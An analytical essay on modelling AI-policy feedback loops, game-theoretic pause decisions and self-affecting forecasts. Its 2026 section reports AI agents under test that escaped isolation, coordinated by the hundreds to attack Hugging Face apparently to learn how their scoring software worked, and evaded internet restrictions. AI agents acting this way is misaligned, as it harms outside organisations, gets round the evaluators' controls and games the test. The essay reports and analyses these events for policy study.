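A computer can work out what the loops do once somebody has fixed the graph's nodes, signs and weights. In politics, the nodes, signs and weights are hard to fix because laws add and remove arrows, and people who read a forecast may act on it.

### Which loops have people proposed?

In a 2023 post, *System dynamics and AI regulation*, the risk writer Losi mapped feedback loops around AI rules. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* reproduces the map and highlights one link, in which ineffective regulation may reduce support for new regulation. The five-factor example has no similar link. If voters see rules fail and conclude that regulation doesn't work, legislators pass weaker rules, which also fail, so the loop is reinforcing. But voters could also blame the same failure on gaps in the rules and demand that somebody close them, which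 would make the loop balancing.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a much larger set of loops. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Workers earn about 60 per cent of American GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI takes over this work, people could lose influence without any AI system trying to seize power. Several of the mechanisms are easy to draw as loops:

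| Loop | Why it reinforces itself |
|---|---|
| AI companies' wealth → favourable policy and public opinion → AI companies' wealth | Money buys influence, which brings in more money |
| One company's reliance on AI → pressure on its rivals → their reliance on AI → pressure on the first company | Each falls behind if it keeps slower human oversight |
| One state's use of AI → pressure on other states → their use of AI → pressure on the first state | Each fears losing military or economic power |
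| Expected automation → less training of people → more automation | Fewer people have the skills to compete with the machines |

A longer loop involves governments. As more tax comes from AI profits and less from wages, governments depend less on their citizens. Citizens then have less influence to protect their jobs, and AI takes over more of the work. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that rely on oil revenue and can ignore their populations.

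All of these loops are reinforcing. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh for including only reinforcing loops, as part of a broader argument that both treat technology as the main driver of events and say too little about how societies react. He thinks they leave out organised resistance, and points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who struck over AI in 2023. He adds that AI threatens the jobs of skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were.

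Jedlička is right that a graph without balancing loops can only predict runaway decline or growth. But Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and argue that AI-assisted surveillance and policing would make protest less effective and that companies would use their wealth to win over governments and public opinion. Jedlička also concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. His examples therefore support adding a balancing loop, but they don't show that it would be strong enough to matter.

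*Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, posted in June 2026 by WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues, presents a stock-and-flow model that includes both kinds of loop. In the model, more capable AI causes harm, harm causes public grievance, and grievance leads to rules that limit capability. But economic dependence on AI funds lobbying, which keeps development going. The model is close to the five-factor example but adds activism, safety research and international regulation.

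### Do the arrows fit the events of 2026?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An investigation published in August by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's scoring software worked.

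The companies reacted before any legislature did. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training. Anthropic had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. It wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI asked for binding regulation on 9 September, according to Reuters in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and for coordination on the speed of progress. By 25 September OpenAI had announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary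 accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

Here is how the six arrows of the running example compare with these events:

| Arrow | Sign | Comparison with 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability → incidents | plus | Fits, although badly isolated tests also played a part |
| Incidents → public concern | plus | Untested, because these events show what companies and officials did and not what the public thought |
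| Public concern → regulation | plus | Weak support at most, since the September accord is voluntary |
| Capability → industry influence | plus | Plausible, since company heads negotiated with the president, but access is not the same as influence |
| Industry influence → regulation | minus | Doubtful, since OpenAI asked for binding rules |
| Regulation → capability | minus | Untested, because the companies paused by their own decision |

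The example also lacks a minus arrow directly from incidents to capability, though the events suggest one. When companies pause training after a breach, they create a balancing loop with only two arrows. This loop can take effect within weeks and without a legislature, but the companies can end it whenever they like.

Even this arrow is hard to specify, because accounts of the cause of OpenAI's September pause differ. The Associated Press linked it to summer incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, said the trigger was an agent that got past internet restrictions on 20 September. The delay on the arrow is a few days in the second account and probably much longer in the first. All of these events may have contributed, along with the Hugging Face breach and the wish to avoid regulation.

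The order of events can also mislead. At the end of September, Reuters confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, was investigating AI companies. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, though the timing of the news makes it look like a response. New York's RAISE Act, a state law on the developers of advanced AI, can't be a response to the breach because the state had finalised it by April. A graph-maker who counted every government action after July as an effect of the breach would make the arrow from incidents to regulation far too strong.

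### When the sign depends on the setting

OpenAI's request for binding rules doesn't prove that industry influence now makes regulation stricter. The company may have changed its mind after the breach. It may also prefer one national law to a different law in each state, in which case its influence could tighten federal rules and loosen New York's. And a company can support regulation in public while lobbying against the details in private.

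Part of the problem is that "industry influence" measures how much power the companies have but not what they want. We could make power and position separate variables and multiply them. Suppose influence runs from 0 to 1, and the industry's position from −1 (no rules) to +1 (strict rules). With influence at 0.6, a position of −0.5 moves regulation by −0.3, while a position of +0.2 moves it by +0.12. More influence makes rules looser in the first case and stricter in the second. A single arrow from influence to regulation can't show this, whatever weight we give it.

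The same is true of other political arrows. An article in Fortune (2026) describes how opening up the economy, which was meant to weaken authoritarian rule, has sometimes made it more violent. According to the article, the effect depends on the regime's own elites, such as party officials and generals. Liberalisation threatens them by giving outsiders money and influence. Where the elites are strong, a dictator needs their support because they could stage a coup. Experts who had studied different countries could therefore give the arrow from open markets to repression opposite signs, and both could be right.

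AI policy differs between countries in this way. Jedlička suggests that the European Union's employment and welfare protections may soften the effect of job losses, and that China's government has more control over how the public hears about AI. If so, the arrow from job losses to public anger is weaker in the EU, and the arrow from incidents to public concern is weaker in China. An average of the American, European and Chinese graphs would then not accurately describe any of the three.

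The best remedy is to keep several rival graphs, each with a note saying when it applies. A panel could draw one graph in which AI companies oppose regulation and another in which they support it, then look for policies that work in both. This makes the conditions explicit and is easy to do when only one or two matter. Five yes-or-no conditions produce 32 possible graphs, which is too many for a panel to draw and read. The panel also needs a way to tell which graph currently applies, or readers will pick the one they prefer.

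### When a few people decide

Arrows in a causal graph describe tendencies, but some of the most important decisions happen only once. Jedlička gives the example of Britain's "gauge war", in which railway companies laid tracks of different widths until Parliament settled the matter with the Gauge Act of 1846. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty others. Both outcomes constrained later railway builders, and both would have been hard to predict from a graph of general economic forces.

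Simulations tend to average out the incidents that stir up public anger. *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* explains that these are usually headline events at unpredictable times, but that its model turns them into an average "incident rate". Suppose major incidents happen independently, at an average of two a year. About 14 per cent of years will have none, and about 32 per cent will have three or more. If a legislature acts only after three incidents in one year, a model with exactly two every year predicts that it will never act. With incidents at random times, it would have about a one in three chance of acting each year.

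Running the simulation many times with random incidents fixes that error, but it doesn't help with a choice that depends on what somebody else will do, such as whether an AI company should pause. A game model is better than a graph for such choices. It lists the players, their options, and how much each player values each outcome.

Suppose two companies can either pause or continue. The numbers are invented, and higher is better:

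| What the companies do | Value to each |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 |
| One continues and the other pauses | 4 for the one that continues, 1 for the other |
| Both continue | 2 |

Each company does better by continuing, whatever the other does (4 rather than 3 if the other pauses, 2 rather than 1 if it continues), so both continue, although both would prefer a joint pause. Suppose a serious breach then makes customers and politicians hostile to any company that continues alone, which lowers the value of doing so from 4 to 2.5. Each company now does better by pausing if the other pauses, but still does better by continuing if the other continues. A joint pause and joint continuation are therefore both stable, and which one happens depends on what each company expects the other to do.

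A causal graph would have an arrow from each company's pace to its rival's, but it wouldn't show that the arrow matters only after the breach. The game also shows why outside evaluators might help, because a company that can check that its rival has paused has less reason to fear pausing alone. The weakness of the game model is that somebody has to choose the payoffs, and a small change in them can reverse the conclusion. If continuing alone after the breach were worth 3.1 instead of 2.5, both companies would carry on.

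Exercises with human players avoid this by letting people make the choices. One player might be the president, another the head of an AI company and a third a foreign government, while an organiser announces incidents and reports the results of each move. Players can take actions that aren't in the graph, such as signing a voluntary accord to prevent a law. The tabletop exercises behind *AI 2027* worked this way. Such exercises are good for finding arrows missing from the graph. They are poor for estimating probabilities, because a few dozen runs with similar players are a small and biased sample, and because players don't face the pressures of the real roles, such as a president's need to answer to voters.

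### When laws redraw the graph

In the examples so far, only the weights or signs of existing arrows changed, but institutions can also create new arrows. Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the authorities. Previously, regulators learned of these incidents only if a company volunteered the information or a journalist found out. In the five-factor example, the reporting requirement would add a path from incidents to regulation that doesn't go through public concern.

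How many incidents are reported through the new path depends on how "serious incident" is defined. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, relying only on one narrow wording could defeat the purpose of the reporting duty. The European Commission's reading includes cybersecurity breaches. LawAI finds this reading persuasive, but it doesn't bind companies or courts. A court could therefore strengthen or weaken this arrow in the graph without any change in AI or public opinion.

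Reporting duties also affect the data that people would use to check the graph. Suppose there are 100 incidents a year and the public learns of 20. A new law cuts incidents to 80 but raises the share made public to 60 per cent, so the number on public record rises to 48. Anyone who used that record to estimate the arrow from regulation to incidents would get the wrong sign.

Companies respond to the wording of rules as well. Paz argues that a developer can split up or rebrand a high-risk system to stay below a legal threshold without making it much safer. Harm may also move to areas that regulators watch less closely. He offers no data on how often this happens, but the incentive is obvious. A graph with a node for "high-risk systems" might then show a success because fewer systems have that label.

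The loops in *Gradual Disempowerment* are harder still to represent because AI weakens the arrows that could restrain it. If a government no longer depends on its citizens' taxes and labour, public concern may have less effect on what it does. In the numerical version of the five-factor example, cutting the weight of that arrow from 0.5 to 0.1 would shrink the balancing loop to a fifth of its strength. *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* calls it a "disempowerment spiral" when a threat damages the capacity to respond to it, as HIV damages the immune system. A graph can include such a case if a node can change the weight of another arrow. Most formats in this field don't allow that, and few experts could say how quickly the weight would fall.

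The usual answer is to revise the graph often. A group could meet every six months, and after each major law or court ruling, to record which arrows it has added, removed or reversed. Paz similarly recommends that governments treat policies as hypotheses to test and revise. Revision keeps the graph current but helps less with forecasting, because the group learns about a new institution only once somebody has proposed or created it. If a law already has a start date, though, the group can draw the new arrow in advance.

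### When capabilities move faster than laws

*Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Leimeister and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "pacing problem" for innovation that outstrips the capacity to regulate it. New York, for example, had finalised its RAISE Act by April 2026, but the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Hugging Face breach, the companies' pauses and the White House accord all happened in between.

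A small model in *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* isolates the problem. It has a capacity that feeds on itself and a limiter that tries to catch up. What matters is how fast the gap between them turns into new limits, compared with how fast the capacity accelerates. A simple pair of equations behaves in the same way:

- growth of capacity = a × (capacity − limiter)
- growth of limiter = c × (capacity − limiter)

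Subtracting the second from the first shows that the gap grows at the rate a − c. If c is smaller than a, the gap widens exponentially. If c equals a, the gap stays the same and capacity grows in a straight line. If c is larger, the gap closes and capacity levels off. Suppose the gap starts at 1 and a is 0.5 per year. With c at 1, capacity rises by 1 more unit before levelling off. With c at 0.6 it rises by 5, and with c at 0.4 it never stops rising.

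Starting earlier doesn't make up for a response that is too slow, because it changes the dates and scale of the curve but not its shape. The model's builders conclude that anything that shortens the steps from incident to rule could matter a great deal, including transparency laws that look too mild to achieve much. That is a reasonable inference from the structure they chose, but they had not yet tested how much their full model's results depend on its settings, and the equations above leave out the delays that can make a balancing loop overshoot.

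Legislators could also write rules that take effect without another vote when a system reaches a given capability. In the graph, this would be an arrow from capability to regulation with almost no delay. Such rules would help only if legislators chose the right capability several years ahead. Cremer and Whittlestone's canaries were designed for that task, but their 2021 graph handled it unevenly.

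### What counts as "regulation"?

The White House accord shows that the node for strictness of regulation is less clear than it seemed when it had two arrows going in and one coming out. The accord adds internal controls and outside auditors, so it could count as stricter regulation. But it is also voluntary, and companies that have signed it can tell legislators that a law is unnecessary.

*Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* includes this effect. Voluntary commitments reduce the perceived need for rules, and companies report on their own compliance with standards that they set low. The paper adds that the industry can narrow the meaning of "safety" to minor problems, which meets some of the political demand without addressing the larger risks. If this is right, "regulation" combines measures that address those risks with weaker ones that reduce demand for them, and an arrow from public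 concern to "regulation" doesn't show which kind the public gets.

It is too early to say whether the accord has had this effect. Voluntary standards can also make binding ones easier to introduce, because they give companies practice and legislators a text to copy. The sign of the arrow from voluntary commitments to binding law therefore depends on the setting too.

The obvious remedy is to split the node. "Regulation" could become voluntary commitments, binding rules and enforcement. This would also address Losi's point about ineffective rules, since a strict law that nobody enforces would no longer count as strict regulation. The example would then grow from five nodes to seven, and from 20 possible arrows to 42. Each new node can be split again, for example into state and federal rules. It is sensible to stop when the parts no longer have different causes or effects that matter to the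 question. Experts will disagree about when that is, but their disagreement will be about specific causes and effects.

### When the experts have a stake in the result

A panel on AI and politics needs people who understand AI companies and governments, and many of them work for one or the other. Jedlička argues that financial interests already distort the debate through motivated reasoning and groupthink. An employee of an AI company may sincerely believe that regulation slows useful research and does little for safety, while owning shares that would lose value if the public disagreed. Campaigners and safety researchers have interests too, since their funding and influence depend partly on how serious the danger seems.

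Bias is not the only problem, because some of these people can also bring about what their arrows predict. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* reports that professional forecasters told OpenAI that delaying the launch of GPT-4 would reduce competitive pressure. OpenAI was the customer for this forecast and would also decide whether to delay the launch. A chief executive who draws an arrow from "rivals continue" to "we continue" is making a prediction, and may also be announcing a policy or making a threat.

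Leaving such people out would remove some of the best information. An organiser could instead ask company staff, officials and campaigners to draw separate graphs, then publish them all with a list of the participants' interests. If a lobbyist and a campaigner both draw an arrow from voluntary commitments to fewer binding rules, it is probably worth taking seriously, because agreement between people with opposed interests is better evidence than agreement within one group. They could still both be wrong, especially if they rely on the same few cases. Rival graphs also make it easy for a minister to choose the one that supports a decision they have already made.

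### When a forecast changes what it forecasts

Unlike weather forecasts, political forecasts can affect what they predict. Jedlička discusses the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank run, in which a sound bank fails because enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could disrupt society before such AI exists, which he calls a "social singularity".

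A warning can lower the probability of the event it predicts, because people who take it seriously try to prevent that event. Suppose a panel publishes a probability p that a serious AI incident will happen next year, and the response to the forecast makes the true probability 0.8 − 0.5p. If the panel publishes 0.8, governments and companies take precautions and the true probability falls to 0.4. If it then publishes 0.4, they relax those precautions and the true probability rises to 0.6. The only forecast that stays correct after publication is the solution to p = 0.8 − 0.5p, which is about 0.53.

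In this case the panel could find the answer by repeatedly correcting its forecast, which would go from 0.8 to 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.55 and so on towards 0.53. This works because each error is half the size of the one before. If a forecast of p made the true probability 1 − p, a panel that started at 0.7 would alternate between 0.7 and 0.3 forever and never reach the correct forecast of 0.5.

Two papers from 1954 examined whether a public forecast can be correct when people react to it. Herbert Simon's *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* considered polls that lead some voters to join the likely winner or help the likely loser. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* considered social forecasts more generally, including price forecasts. Both concluded that people's reactions don't by themselves rule out a correct forecast.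 If the outcome lies within fixed limits and responds continuously to the forecast, at least one forecast will be correct after people have reacted to it.

When the panel forecasts a single probability, the true probability can't be below a published forecast of 0 or above a published forecast of 1. So if the true probability changes without jumps as the forecast moves from 0 to 1, the two must be equal for at least one forecast.

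Political responses may not change continuously with a published forecast. For example, a parliament might pass an emergency law if the published risk is 0.5 or more, and the law might cut the true risk from 0.8 to 0.2. A forecast below 0.5 would then be too low, because the risk would stay at 0.8 without the law, and a forecast of 0.5 or more would be too high, because the law would pass. No published forecast would be correct in this case. Votes, vetoes, legal thresholds and single decisions by presidents and chief executives all create jumps of this kind.

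A defender of the 1954 result can reply that nobody knows exactly where a parliament's threshold lies, which smooths out the jump. Suppose the true risk falls in a straight line from 0.8 to 0.2 as the published figure rises from 0.45 to 0.55. A published forecast of 0.5 is then correct. But if a panel publishes 0.52 by mistake, the true risk drops to 0.38, and the panel's error grows from 0.02 to 0.14. The existence of a correct forecast helps little if the panel would have to know the politicians' reactions almost perfectly to find it.

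There can also be more than one correct forecast. A prediction about whether a bank will survive a run may come true either way, because customers may panic if they hear it will fail and stay calm if they hear it will survive. The same could happen in an AI race. If a respected panel says that a rival country will soon build superintelligence, the government may start a crash programme, and the rival may respond with its own. If the panel says that the rival is moving slowly, both may relax. The panel can't choose between these forecasts on accuracy alone, so the choice becomes political.

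A panel that cares more about safety than accuracy is also tempted to exaggerate the risk. In the first example, publishing 0.53 is accurate, but publishing 1 would lower the true risk to 0.3. This works only until readers notice the exaggeration. An honest early warning may also look wrong afterwards because it helped prevent the outcome it predicted.

The best remedy is to publish conditional forecasts, for example that the risk is 0.8 if nobody acts and 0.3 if parliament passes a particular law. Parliament's reaction then determines which condition applies, but it needn't make either number wrong. A causal graph suits this format well because it already consists of claims about what leads to what. Some reactions can still make a conditional forecast wrong. A company that reads "0.3 if the law passes" may take more risks after the law passes, raising the risk above 0.3, so the panel would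 have to add that reaction to the graph as another arrow.
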